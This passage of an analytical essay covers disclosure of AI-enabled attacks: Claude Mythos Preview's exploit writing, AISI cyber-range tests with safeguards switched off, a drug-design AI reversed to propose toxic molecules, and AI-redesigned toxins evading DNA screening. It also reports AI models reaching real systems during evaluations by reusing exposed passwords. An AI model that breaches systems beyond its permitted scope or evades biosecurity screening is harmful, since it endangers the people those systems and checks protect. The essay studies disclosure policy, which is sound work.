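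The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Madhavapeddy is mostly concerned with the time before a patch and McKee with the time after. A project could keep a flaw secret until it releases the patch, and a researcher could publish an exploit later. They disagree only about the first days or weeks after the patch. A researcher could help settle that in each case by giving a cheap model the patch before deciding whether to publish. If the model quickly produces a working exploit, withholding another one protects hardly anyone. If it fails, as most of the attackers in October seem to have failed, waiting a few weeks could still protect many people.

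Neither approach helps people who never install the patch. OpenAI asks whether governments or companies should exploit a vulnerability to repair machines they own but can no longer log in to. It also imagines a scanner that would constantly search the whole internet for vulnerable websites and either warn their owners or repair the sites. Repairing other people's servers would take an exploit as reliable as the one Trail of Bits kept private, and whoever ran the scanner would have to keep that exploit from being stolen.

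## Claude Mythos Preview and the UK cyber range tests

A company whose AI model can write exploits has to decide whether to release the model, as well as whether to publish the exploits. OpenAI made an early decision about releasing a risky model in 2019 with GPT-2, although it was worried about fake text rather than hacking. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI's reasoning that larger versions tended to write more coherently, so people might misuse them more. OpenAI therefore released the smallest of four versions first and used the time between releases to study the risks, a policy it called staged release. Its report on the policy, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), also covers research with outside partners.

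When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019, it had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing but had found "no strong evidence of misuse". In a survey, people gave the largest version's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest, so withholding it longer seemed to have little benefit. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda.

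This doesn't show that the original fear was groundless, because for most of those nine months OpenAI had offered the public only the smaller versions, though two students had built their own copy of the largest. OpenAI also admitted that it could not know of every threat and expected more misuse once such models wrote more reliably. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had released Grover in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but doubted that it deserved so much fanfare. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, answered that the field needed examples to learn from before making more serious decisions.

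### What Anthropic said the model could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) said that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, usually without help after the first request. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked it for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

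The company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. In several hundred attempts on known Firefox flaws, it produced two working exploits, while Mythos Preview produced 181. These exploits ran in a test program that lacked the browser's sandbox, a protection that limits the damage an attack can do, so they would not have taken over a user's computer by themselves.

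Anthropic also gave the model a list of 100 Linux flaws reported in 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote a working exploit for more than half of them. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Anyday later did the same kind of work with a free model for much less money, though Anyday counted crashes as well as complete exploits.

The post reports the model's failures fairly openly. In several thousand scans of Linux, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not turn any of them into a working remote attack. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine but not control it. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, was more serious because it gave anyone on the internet full control of some servers.

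### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

| Material | Who got it in April 2026 | Degree of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test results and a long report on the model | Everyone | Claim with supporting evidence |
| Accounts of a few patched flaws and how to exploit them | Everyone | Description of the method |
| The other flaws, more than 99 per cent of the total | The software's makers, once reviewers had checked each report | Bare claim to everyone else |
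| The model | About 50 organisations | Complete working tool for those organisations only |

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the 244-page report on the model was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling. It covered tests of the model's hacking skills and general behaviour.

The company chose Linux flaws for which patches had been available for over a year as its detailed examples of complex exploits. Carlini and colleagues judged that these accounts added no risk. That is probably close to right, though some machines are never patched and a skilled reader might learn a technique that works on other flaws.

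Anthropic used three methods to vouch for what it withheld. For fifteen of the unpublished reports and exploits, it printed a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. In practice, nobody can work out the file from its hash or produce a different file with the same hash. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can calculate its hash and confirm that the company already had that exact file in April. Until then the hash proves very little because, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, the file could be empty.

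Anthropic promised to publish each of these documents within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. It had not yet sent some reports, which were still waiting for review, so readers could not work out every deadline from the post. Fifteen hashes are also few compared with the thousands of serious flaws that Anthropic said it had found.

The second method was human review. Professional contractors examined 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 per cent of cases and were within one level in 98 per cent. Anthropic calculated that, if the remaining reports were as accurate, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws. However, the contractors worked for Anthropic, which first sent them the flaws it considered most severe, so the 198 reports were not a random sample.

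The third was to let outsiders use the model, including organisations with no reason to flatter Anthropic.

### Early access and the length of the head start

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

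Carlini and colleagues justified this with the history of fuzzing. People feared that the first widely used fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but today fuzzers mostly help defenders. Anthropic expected AI models to follow the same course after a difficult transition. It wanted defenders to use the transition to fix the most important software, much as Landolt and colleagues recommend. Fuzzing helped defenders because people worked to fix the bugs it found, so the comparison holds only if maintainers can fix bugs as fast as the model finds them.

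In April, fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws had been fully patched. The patched flaws included the OpenBSD flaw, several in the video software FFmpeg and a group in Linux. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that the initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* says that Anthropic now saw checking, reporting and patching as the bottleneck.

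Another developer caught up quickly. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 solved an average of 71.4 per cent of the hardest tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the two models as similarly capable. Many Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so their lead was longer than 23 days. It may still have been shorter than the 71 days PHP's developers needed to patch one flaw after receiving proof that it was exploitable.

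However, OpenAI controls access to its models, so GPT-5.5 did not by itself give criminals an unrestricted tool. They can get one by downloading an open-weight model, whose maker can't cut them off. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that these models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten. With that lag, a free equivalent of Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026, though AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps. The Anyday test shows that by November a free model could do at least part of the work.

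### What a cyber range measures

AISI once relied mainly on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a model has to break into something and retrieve hidden text. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were too simple and unrealistic to assess advanced models. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many connected computers. An attacker starts with some access to the network and must move from machine to machine to reach a goal. A range measures whether a model can plan a long attack, recover from mistakes and complete the attack.

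Most ranges have nobody defending them, so a model can set off an alarm without consequence. A real intruder who did so might lose access within minutes. Success on such a range shows that a model can find a way through a network, but not that it could do so while defenders were trying to stop it.

| Published in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
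| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. According to AISI, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it and averaged 22 steps across all its attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* stressed that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself. The following month, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed both AISI ranges. The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI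 Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The same article reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

### The Zero Energy result

AISI then built a much harder network called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months on it with the security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The designers of earlier ranges had planted a route through them. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says Zero Energy had no planted route, so a model had to find a weakness that the designers did not know about or had failed to remove.

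AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem, not a failed attack, stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

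GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to compromise the network, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both cost roughly $10 or $11 an hour, so the newer model was cheaper mainly because it was faster. The five-hour figure in many headlines comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50.

Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence, but it doesn't mean the model can't fail. A model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would produce twelve in a row about once in twenty tries. More importantly, all the runs were on one network. They show that the model could reliably beat Zero Energy, but not how many real companies' networks it could beat.

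The conditions also helped the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, which normally block requests for help with hacking. Nobody was defending the network. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, and getting into a well-run network can be the hardest part of attacking it. Repeating the runs with the error corrected would show whether the models succeed as often without the extra access.

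| AISI disclosed | AISI's runs left open |
|---|---|
| Success rate, time and cost | Whether the safeguards would have stopped the attack |
| Who built and reviewed the network | Whether human defenders would have noticed in time |
| That earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol always failed | Whether other companies' latest models could do the same |
| The setup error | How often the models would succeed from the intended starting point |

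On the scale from bare claim to complete tool, AISI's report is a claim with detailed measurements. Zero Energy is not a real company's network, so reporting its defeat does not expose a particular victim, and readers could not repeat the attack without the models. But OpenAI had put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale about two weeks earlier, so paying customers already had the tool, except for a way around its safeguards. How safe it was to release the model depends largely on how hard the safeguards are to get around, which this test did not measure.

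*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports results from tasks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy tasks and 39 per cent of the hard ones, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14 and 17 per cent. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category. These results confirm a large improvement but suggest that some real targets were still beyond GPT-6 Astra.

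### Were the announcements marketing?

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models they describe as dangerous, and a frightening announcement also advertises a model's capabilities. Anthropic was not offering Mythos Preview to the public, but limiting access can also attract interest, and partners were to pay for the model once their free credits ran out.

The best test of this objection is evidence that the seller did not produce. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits. AISI found that it was the first model that could finish its range, and maintainers released patches for real flaws. The central claim was therefore true. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, also found a large improvement over earlier models, but they work for Anthropic,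 so their study does less to answer the objection.

Some results were presented as more impressive than they were. The age of the 27-year-old flaw shows only that nobody had noticed it, and the flaw only caused crashes. Anthropic did warn against quoting the $50 cost of the successful run on OpenBSD, because it had paid nearly $20,000 for a thousand runs without knowing which would succeed. AISI has no model to sell, but a testing body also gains attention from dramatic results. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the tests.

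### What a result tells rivals and criminals

An AI company might put more effort into its models' hacking skills after seeing a competitor's results, much as Bontchev's friend wrote a new kind of virus after hearing that it would be hard.

This is unlikely for Mythos Preview, because rivals were already moving toward similar capabilities. OpenAI could hardly have trained GPT-5.5 in response to an announcement made 23 days before AISI published its results. Carlini and colleagues say that they did not train Mythos Preview specifically for hacking, and that its skills came from general improvements in programming and reasoning. AISI takes a similar view. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

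Criminals may learn more from the practical details. Anthropic outlined how its staff directed the model, and AISI published what an attack cost. A gang that had assumed AI hacking needed a large budget might reconsider after reading that $168 was enough. But the method was simple, and the price applied to a model that the gang could not use without getting round its safeguards. Defenders also need the price to estimate how many attackers could afford such an attack. Publishing the cost of attacks therefore seems reasonable for closed models. The case for publishing would be weaker if anyone could download a model that did as well.

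### Checking what Anthropic withheld

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) says the restricted release is in many respects the kind of responsible disclosure that researchers have long urged. But it cautions that outsiders could not examine most of the flaws, and that a company might exaggerate their number or severity without anyone finding out for months.

When Intel called Ferguson's attack theoretical, buyers had only two competing claims to go on. The evidence for Mythos Preview was better, because AISI could test the model itself without seeing the flaws it had found. Such a test can confirm what the model is able to do, but not how many flaws it found. The public still depends on Anthropic, its contractors and its partners for that number, and many of the partners had business relationships with the company. An independent reviewer could settle the question by checking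 a random sample of a few hundred unpublished reports and publishing how many were real, which would reveal nothing useful to attackers.

### Does early access favour large firms?

The first partners were mostly very large companies, some of which sell security products. A small competitor could not use the same model to check its own software. Governments had uneven access as well. In April, Axios reported that the National Security Agency could use Mythos Preview but that CISA, which helps protect American civilian networks, could not.

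Part of the reply is that when a large company fixes its software, the people who use it are protected too. Only Microsoft can patch Windows, and a small shop that uses Windows benefits without access to the model. This argument doesn't cover software made by smaller companies, or a hospital whose main weakness is how it has set up its own network. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. They started about two months after the first group was announced. By then GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos Preview in AISI's tests.

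OpenAI later addressed the same problem with subsidies. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes subsidised models, training and technical help over six months for organisations that could not otherwise afford them. OpenAI announced this on the day it released GPT-6 Astra, so these organisations got no head start over its other customers. The subsidy may also win OpenAI future customers. In October Anthropic replaced its list of partners with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. This is fairer in principle, but a small organisation still needs someone with the time and skill to use the model.

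### Effects on defence, policy and attackers

In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies had issued patches at record rates since June, when the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned about AI hacking. In November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that Linux developers had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

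AI probably deserves much of the credit for finding these flaws, but Anthropic's public announcement deserves less. The Glasswing partners had private access to the model and maintainers received private reports, so they could have fixed the same flaws without the announcement, at least until the news leaked. The announcement could have added urgency among people outside the programme. To measure that, someone could compare how quickly projects with and without early access fixed known flaws before and after 7 April. A faster pace among those without access would suggest that publicity had helped, provided no better free tool had appeared at the same time.

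The Zero Energy result is more directly linked to official advice. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the same day as AISI's results. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice as connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing patches within hours. The government's advice had changed, but a few days later it was too early to know whether anyone had acted on it. The UK government was also trying out advanced models in its own defences, and *When AI Leaves the Lab* cites Mythos and GPT-5.5 as examples of the change that made this worthwhile.

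According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in mid-November, before OpenAI released the model. The results could have influenced the release, although AISI published them only afterwards. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The company said it had therefore tested its safeguards and security more heavily. AISI later agreed that both models met the threshold, which gives outsiders some reason to trust OpenAI's assessment.

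Testing models can cause trouble. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords. The Bulgarian virus writers had similar accidents when their viruses got out on borrowed disks. Evaluators can reduce this risk by disconnecting the test network from the internet, as Anthropic did when it searched open-source programs with Mythos Preview.

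Martin reported in early November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws discovered. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Both reports can be true if many attackers used AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway.

The NCSC said these attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, using cheap open models or illegally resold access together with widely available software that others had written to test companies' defences. So the clearest help came from complete tools, as with Mimikatz, and the NCSC's account doesn't trace any attack to what Anthropic or AISI had published. The publicity may still have led some criminals to try AI sooner. But by September open models were also approaching the level that closed ones had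 reached in the spring, so the timing alone can't separate the effect of the publicity from that of better open models.

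## Toxic molecules and redesigned proteins: demonstrations with no patch to install

Almost every demonstration described so far involved software, which somebody could usually repair. In 2022 an American drug company reported that its AI had designed thousands of toxic molecules, and no update could stop others from doing the same. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI could disguise dangerous proteins from the software meant to catch them. The makers of that software updated it before the public heard of the problem.

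### Forty thousand toxic molecules

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss government conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small firm in North Carolina, to give a talk on how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. The firm's staff had never considered this. Their software proposes new molecules and scores them. It normally favours those that seem likely to treat a disease and marks down those that seem toxic. For the talk, Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, and Sean Ekins, the chief executive, made it favour toxicity instead.

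In less than six hours, the software produced about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the researchers used open-source data and a 2015 Mac. The molecules included known chemical weapons that had not been in the training data, as well as many new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

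Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors described the experiment in a short commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. They published the general idea, the number of molecules, the time it took and a chart of predicted toxicity. They withheld the new molecules and the details of the scoring, though the journal's reviewers could see the scoring details. Ekins says in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the Swiss organisers approved the text before he submitted it, and that the editor and reviewers then made further cuts.

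This description of the method was incomplete, but the main idea was reversing the scoring, and a reader who already worked with such software would understand that from one sentence. The researchers admitted that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, and the team did not check whether a chemist could make them. The toxicity figures were predictions from a model trained mainly on pesticides, pollutants and medicines. The new molecules were very unlike those, and such predictions are often least reliable for unfamiliar molecules. Still, the software had generated real chemical weapons that were not in its training data, so some of the new molecules may well have been toxic too.

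Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past programmes, things that seemed possible in theory had often failed in practice. She thought it premature to regulate the software before anyone had shown that it made weapons easier to develop. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objected that the world already had enough chemical warfare agents. If so, a longer list of candidates would be little help to most attackers, because making and using a poison is harder than choosing one. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought the software's speed could still help someone develop a weapon sooner.

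Officials were very interested. Ekins lists contacts in 2022 with the White House, the FBI and the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. He was also invited to a workshop involving the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Two years later, the firm's slides were still part of a US government seminar on chemical security (CISA, 2024).

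Most of these contacts were talks and meetings, and it is hard to identify a safeguard built because of them. The firm promised to restrict access to any models it offered to the public in future. Ekins later said that publishing had led to more discussion of misuse, but asked, "should it have even happened?"

Someone else could easily have had the same idea without the commentary, since hundreds of companies used similar software. This limits both how much the commentary helped attackers and how much credit it deserves for the warning. But the firm's own surprise suggests that many drug designers had not thought about the danger.

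### Proteins that screening software did not recognise

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Each is a chain of amino acids, and their order determines the shape the chain folds into. That shape largely determines what the protein does. Scientists who design a protein on a computer usually order the DNA that encodes it from a specialist supplier. Since at least 2010, major suppliers have checked who the customer is and what the DNA encodes. Their software looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences, much as early virus scanners looked for signatures.

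In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxin's sequence while preserving its shape. Mark Washburn had done something similar in 1990 with the 1260 computer virus, which changed its code but kept its function. Wittmann generated thousands of versions of one well-known toxin. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* says that two suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, tested them against their screening software, while The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, says four did. Both report that virtually all the versions passed the screening.

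A White House biosecurity official called this the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity. According to The Tech, Greg McKelvey, then the National Security Council's biosecurity lead, advised the team not to distribute its paper. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's software security staff and modelled the response on coordinated disclosure. Wittmann says in a Microsoft podcast that all the major screening systems had a fix within a week or two.

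The first repair dealt with a single toxin, so the team spent months testing whether it worked more widely. They chose 62 toxins and ten viral proteins, and made roughly 76,000 redesigned versions of them (Science News, *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*). In about July 2024, the team told the suppliers' international consortium, which has more than 40 members in ten countries. They released a first version of the paper that December, and the journal Science published the final one in October 2025 (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, 2025).

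| Sequences tested | Stage | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigned versions of one toxin | Before any repair | Almost none |
| The 72 original proteins | Before the wider repair | Nearly all |
| Redesigned versions of the 72 proteins | Before the wider repair | Varied by tool, under 25 per cent for one |
| Redesigned versions most likely to work | After the wider repair | 97 per cent on average |

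The under-25 per cent figure comes from *Made-to-order bioweapons?*, a news story in Science, and the 97 per cent figure from the December 2024 paper *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. They aren't an exact before-and-after comparison, because the first is the worst result from a single tool and the second is an average over several tools. The second also counts only the versions that a computer judged most likely to work like the original.

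As with the toxic molecules, nobody had made the proteins, so the team could not know which versions were dangerous. Every copy of 1260 that Washburn's program produced was supposed to run, but a protein with the right predicted shape may do nothing. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues tested this in a laboratory with harmless proteins in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (2025). They found that current AI could not reliably rewrite a protein to escape detection and still work. Testing the designs also took a lot of time, skill and money. Horvitz and James Diggans of Twist co-wrote the paper, so the check was not independent, but they had little reason to play down their own discovery.

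The original weakness was therefore probably less dangerous than the early results suggested. Diggans told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried to order malicious proteins. Attacks exploiting ProxyLogon, by contrast, had begun before the patch.

### Who gets the sensitive data

The repair took weeks, but the team spent most of the next two years deciding what to publish. Some experts told them to publish everything so that others could build defences, and some told them to share nothing. They submitted a paper that left out several details, and Science's reviewers asked for some of them.

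Scientific journals had long struggled with this problem. In 2003 a group of 32 editors asked authors to include enough detail for independent verification and to remove dangerous information, according to The Scientist's *New standards for publication of sensitive research*. Sometimes an author can't do both in a public document.

Wittmann and colleagues handed the sensitive material to IBBIS, a non-profit organisation that works on biological security. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead, describes three levels of sensitivity:

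1. The redesigned protein sequences.
2. The sequences together with a record of which ones the software caught.
3. The code that produced them.

The authors asked how much each would help (its "uplift") someone who could already assemble the freely available tools. Based on the answers, they could publish more than they had in December 2024.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that applicants give IBBIS their name, affiliation and intended use, and that a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement restricting what they may share. The rules allow IBBIS to release material once it is no longer dangerous, and to pass the archive to another organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft's team provided an endowment to pay for the system indefinitely.

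Alexanian says that most people with a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one, should get access. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply. This is fairer than leaving each author to answer emails, but it is not fully independent. Alexanian is both IBBIS's technical lead and an author of the paper, so a critic trying to show that the results were wrong would have to apply to a co-author's organisation. IBBIS could reduce this concern by publishing how many requests it refuses and having someone else hear appeals.

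### Does coordinated disclosure need a patch?

Shevlane and Dafoe warned against applying software disclosure practices where nobody can write a patch. These two cases mostly support that warning. Wittmann and colleagues could follow the usual software procedure because the few companies that ran the screening software could repair it without alerting anyone else. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis. Secrets are easier to keep in such a small field, but few people are available to deal with the next problem.

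Urbina and Ekins had no equivalent of a software vendor to notify. They could inform governments, but no company could remove the ability to score toxicity from existing drug-design software. A 90-day deadline would have passed with nothing fixed. They could only decide how much detail to leave out. After that, delaying publication would have made people safer only if governments had used the time to prepare.

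But the lack of a patch doesn't show that they were wrong to publish. No misuse of their commentary is publicly known, and anyone who tried to misuse it would still have to do all the laboratory work. A demonstration that gave attackers a complete weapon when no defence existed would be a much harder test of the argument for publishing. Neither case comes close to that, and no responsible researcher would create such a demonstration to settle the argument.

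The repair to the protein-screening software was also weaker than most software patches because, like an antivirus update, it only lets the software recognise more of the proteins AI can design. Alexanian expects this approach to stop working as AI designs proteins that resemble nothing in nature. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre also thought that predicting which newly invented proteins might be dangerous would be a significant challenge. The software would have to work out what a protein does instead of what it looks like.

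Some customers can also avoid the suppliers by making DNA on their own machines. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that a 2023 US executive order encouraged the makers of such machines to screen their buyers. These machines are like computers that never receive a patch, but their owners may have bought them for good reasons and not know that anything is missing.

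### What evaluators of AI models publish

People who test language models on biology face the same choice as Urbina and Ekins, because the skill they report may appear in any good model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with limited training in biology who used language models could match or beat experts on computer-based tasks. The researchers acknowledged that this news might attract the wrong people, but published it because they thought hiding it would leave governments unprepared. They gave only combined results and no instructions.

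*BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models reveal dangerous medical and biological information, sets out a more detailed policy. Anyone can get the scoring rules, the analysis code, the overall results, and versions of the prompts and answers with placeholders for the sensitive details. Access to other material is restricted. Outsiders can therefore check the arithmetic and see how the test works, but they can't fully judge whether a model's answer would have helped an attacker, because that depends on the missing details.

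Biological tests can be misleading in ways that a total score hides. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that success on written or computer-based tasks may not predict success in a laboratory. It adds that a model can solve some tests that use genetic sequences by using simple clues such as sequence length. A reader who sees only the score can't tell whether the model understood the biology or noticed that the dangerous sequences were longer.

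Withholding information from official testers causes a similar problem. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes how a company can protect its secrets by telling outside evaluators less, though this makes their evaluations less accurate. For example, a model may fail to answer a dangerous question because it lacks the knowledge or because it has hidden instructions to refuse. An evaluator who can't see the instructions might mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge and report that the model is harmless.

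Much of what critics want disclosed would not help anyone make a weapon, so the risk of misuse is a poor excuse for leaving it out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* criticizes reports that describe a model as better than the average human but omit how expert the humans were. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluators disclose whether they tested earlier versions of a model and left out the results, and explain how they decide what to withhold. It also asks them to report any use of cryptographic commitments, such as the hashes Anthropic published for flaws it had not disclosed.

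For the information that is dangerous, tiered access through IBBIS is a better model than permanent secrecy. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes extending tiered access to the tools themselves, with stricter conditions for riskier ones. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares this plan with a proposal in *Science* to control access to biological data. Both proposals come too late for tools that people have already downloaded, including those Wittmann used.

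The protein team's experience suggests that critics are right to ask for more data. Alexanian says that other protein designers found the December 2024 paper more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained results. Diggans wants someone to repeat the test every six months, since the AI tools in the original study were already two years old when Science published it. Suppliers could still repair their software quickly, but if each study took nearly two years to publish, as the team's did, outside scientists would always be checking results several tests out of date.
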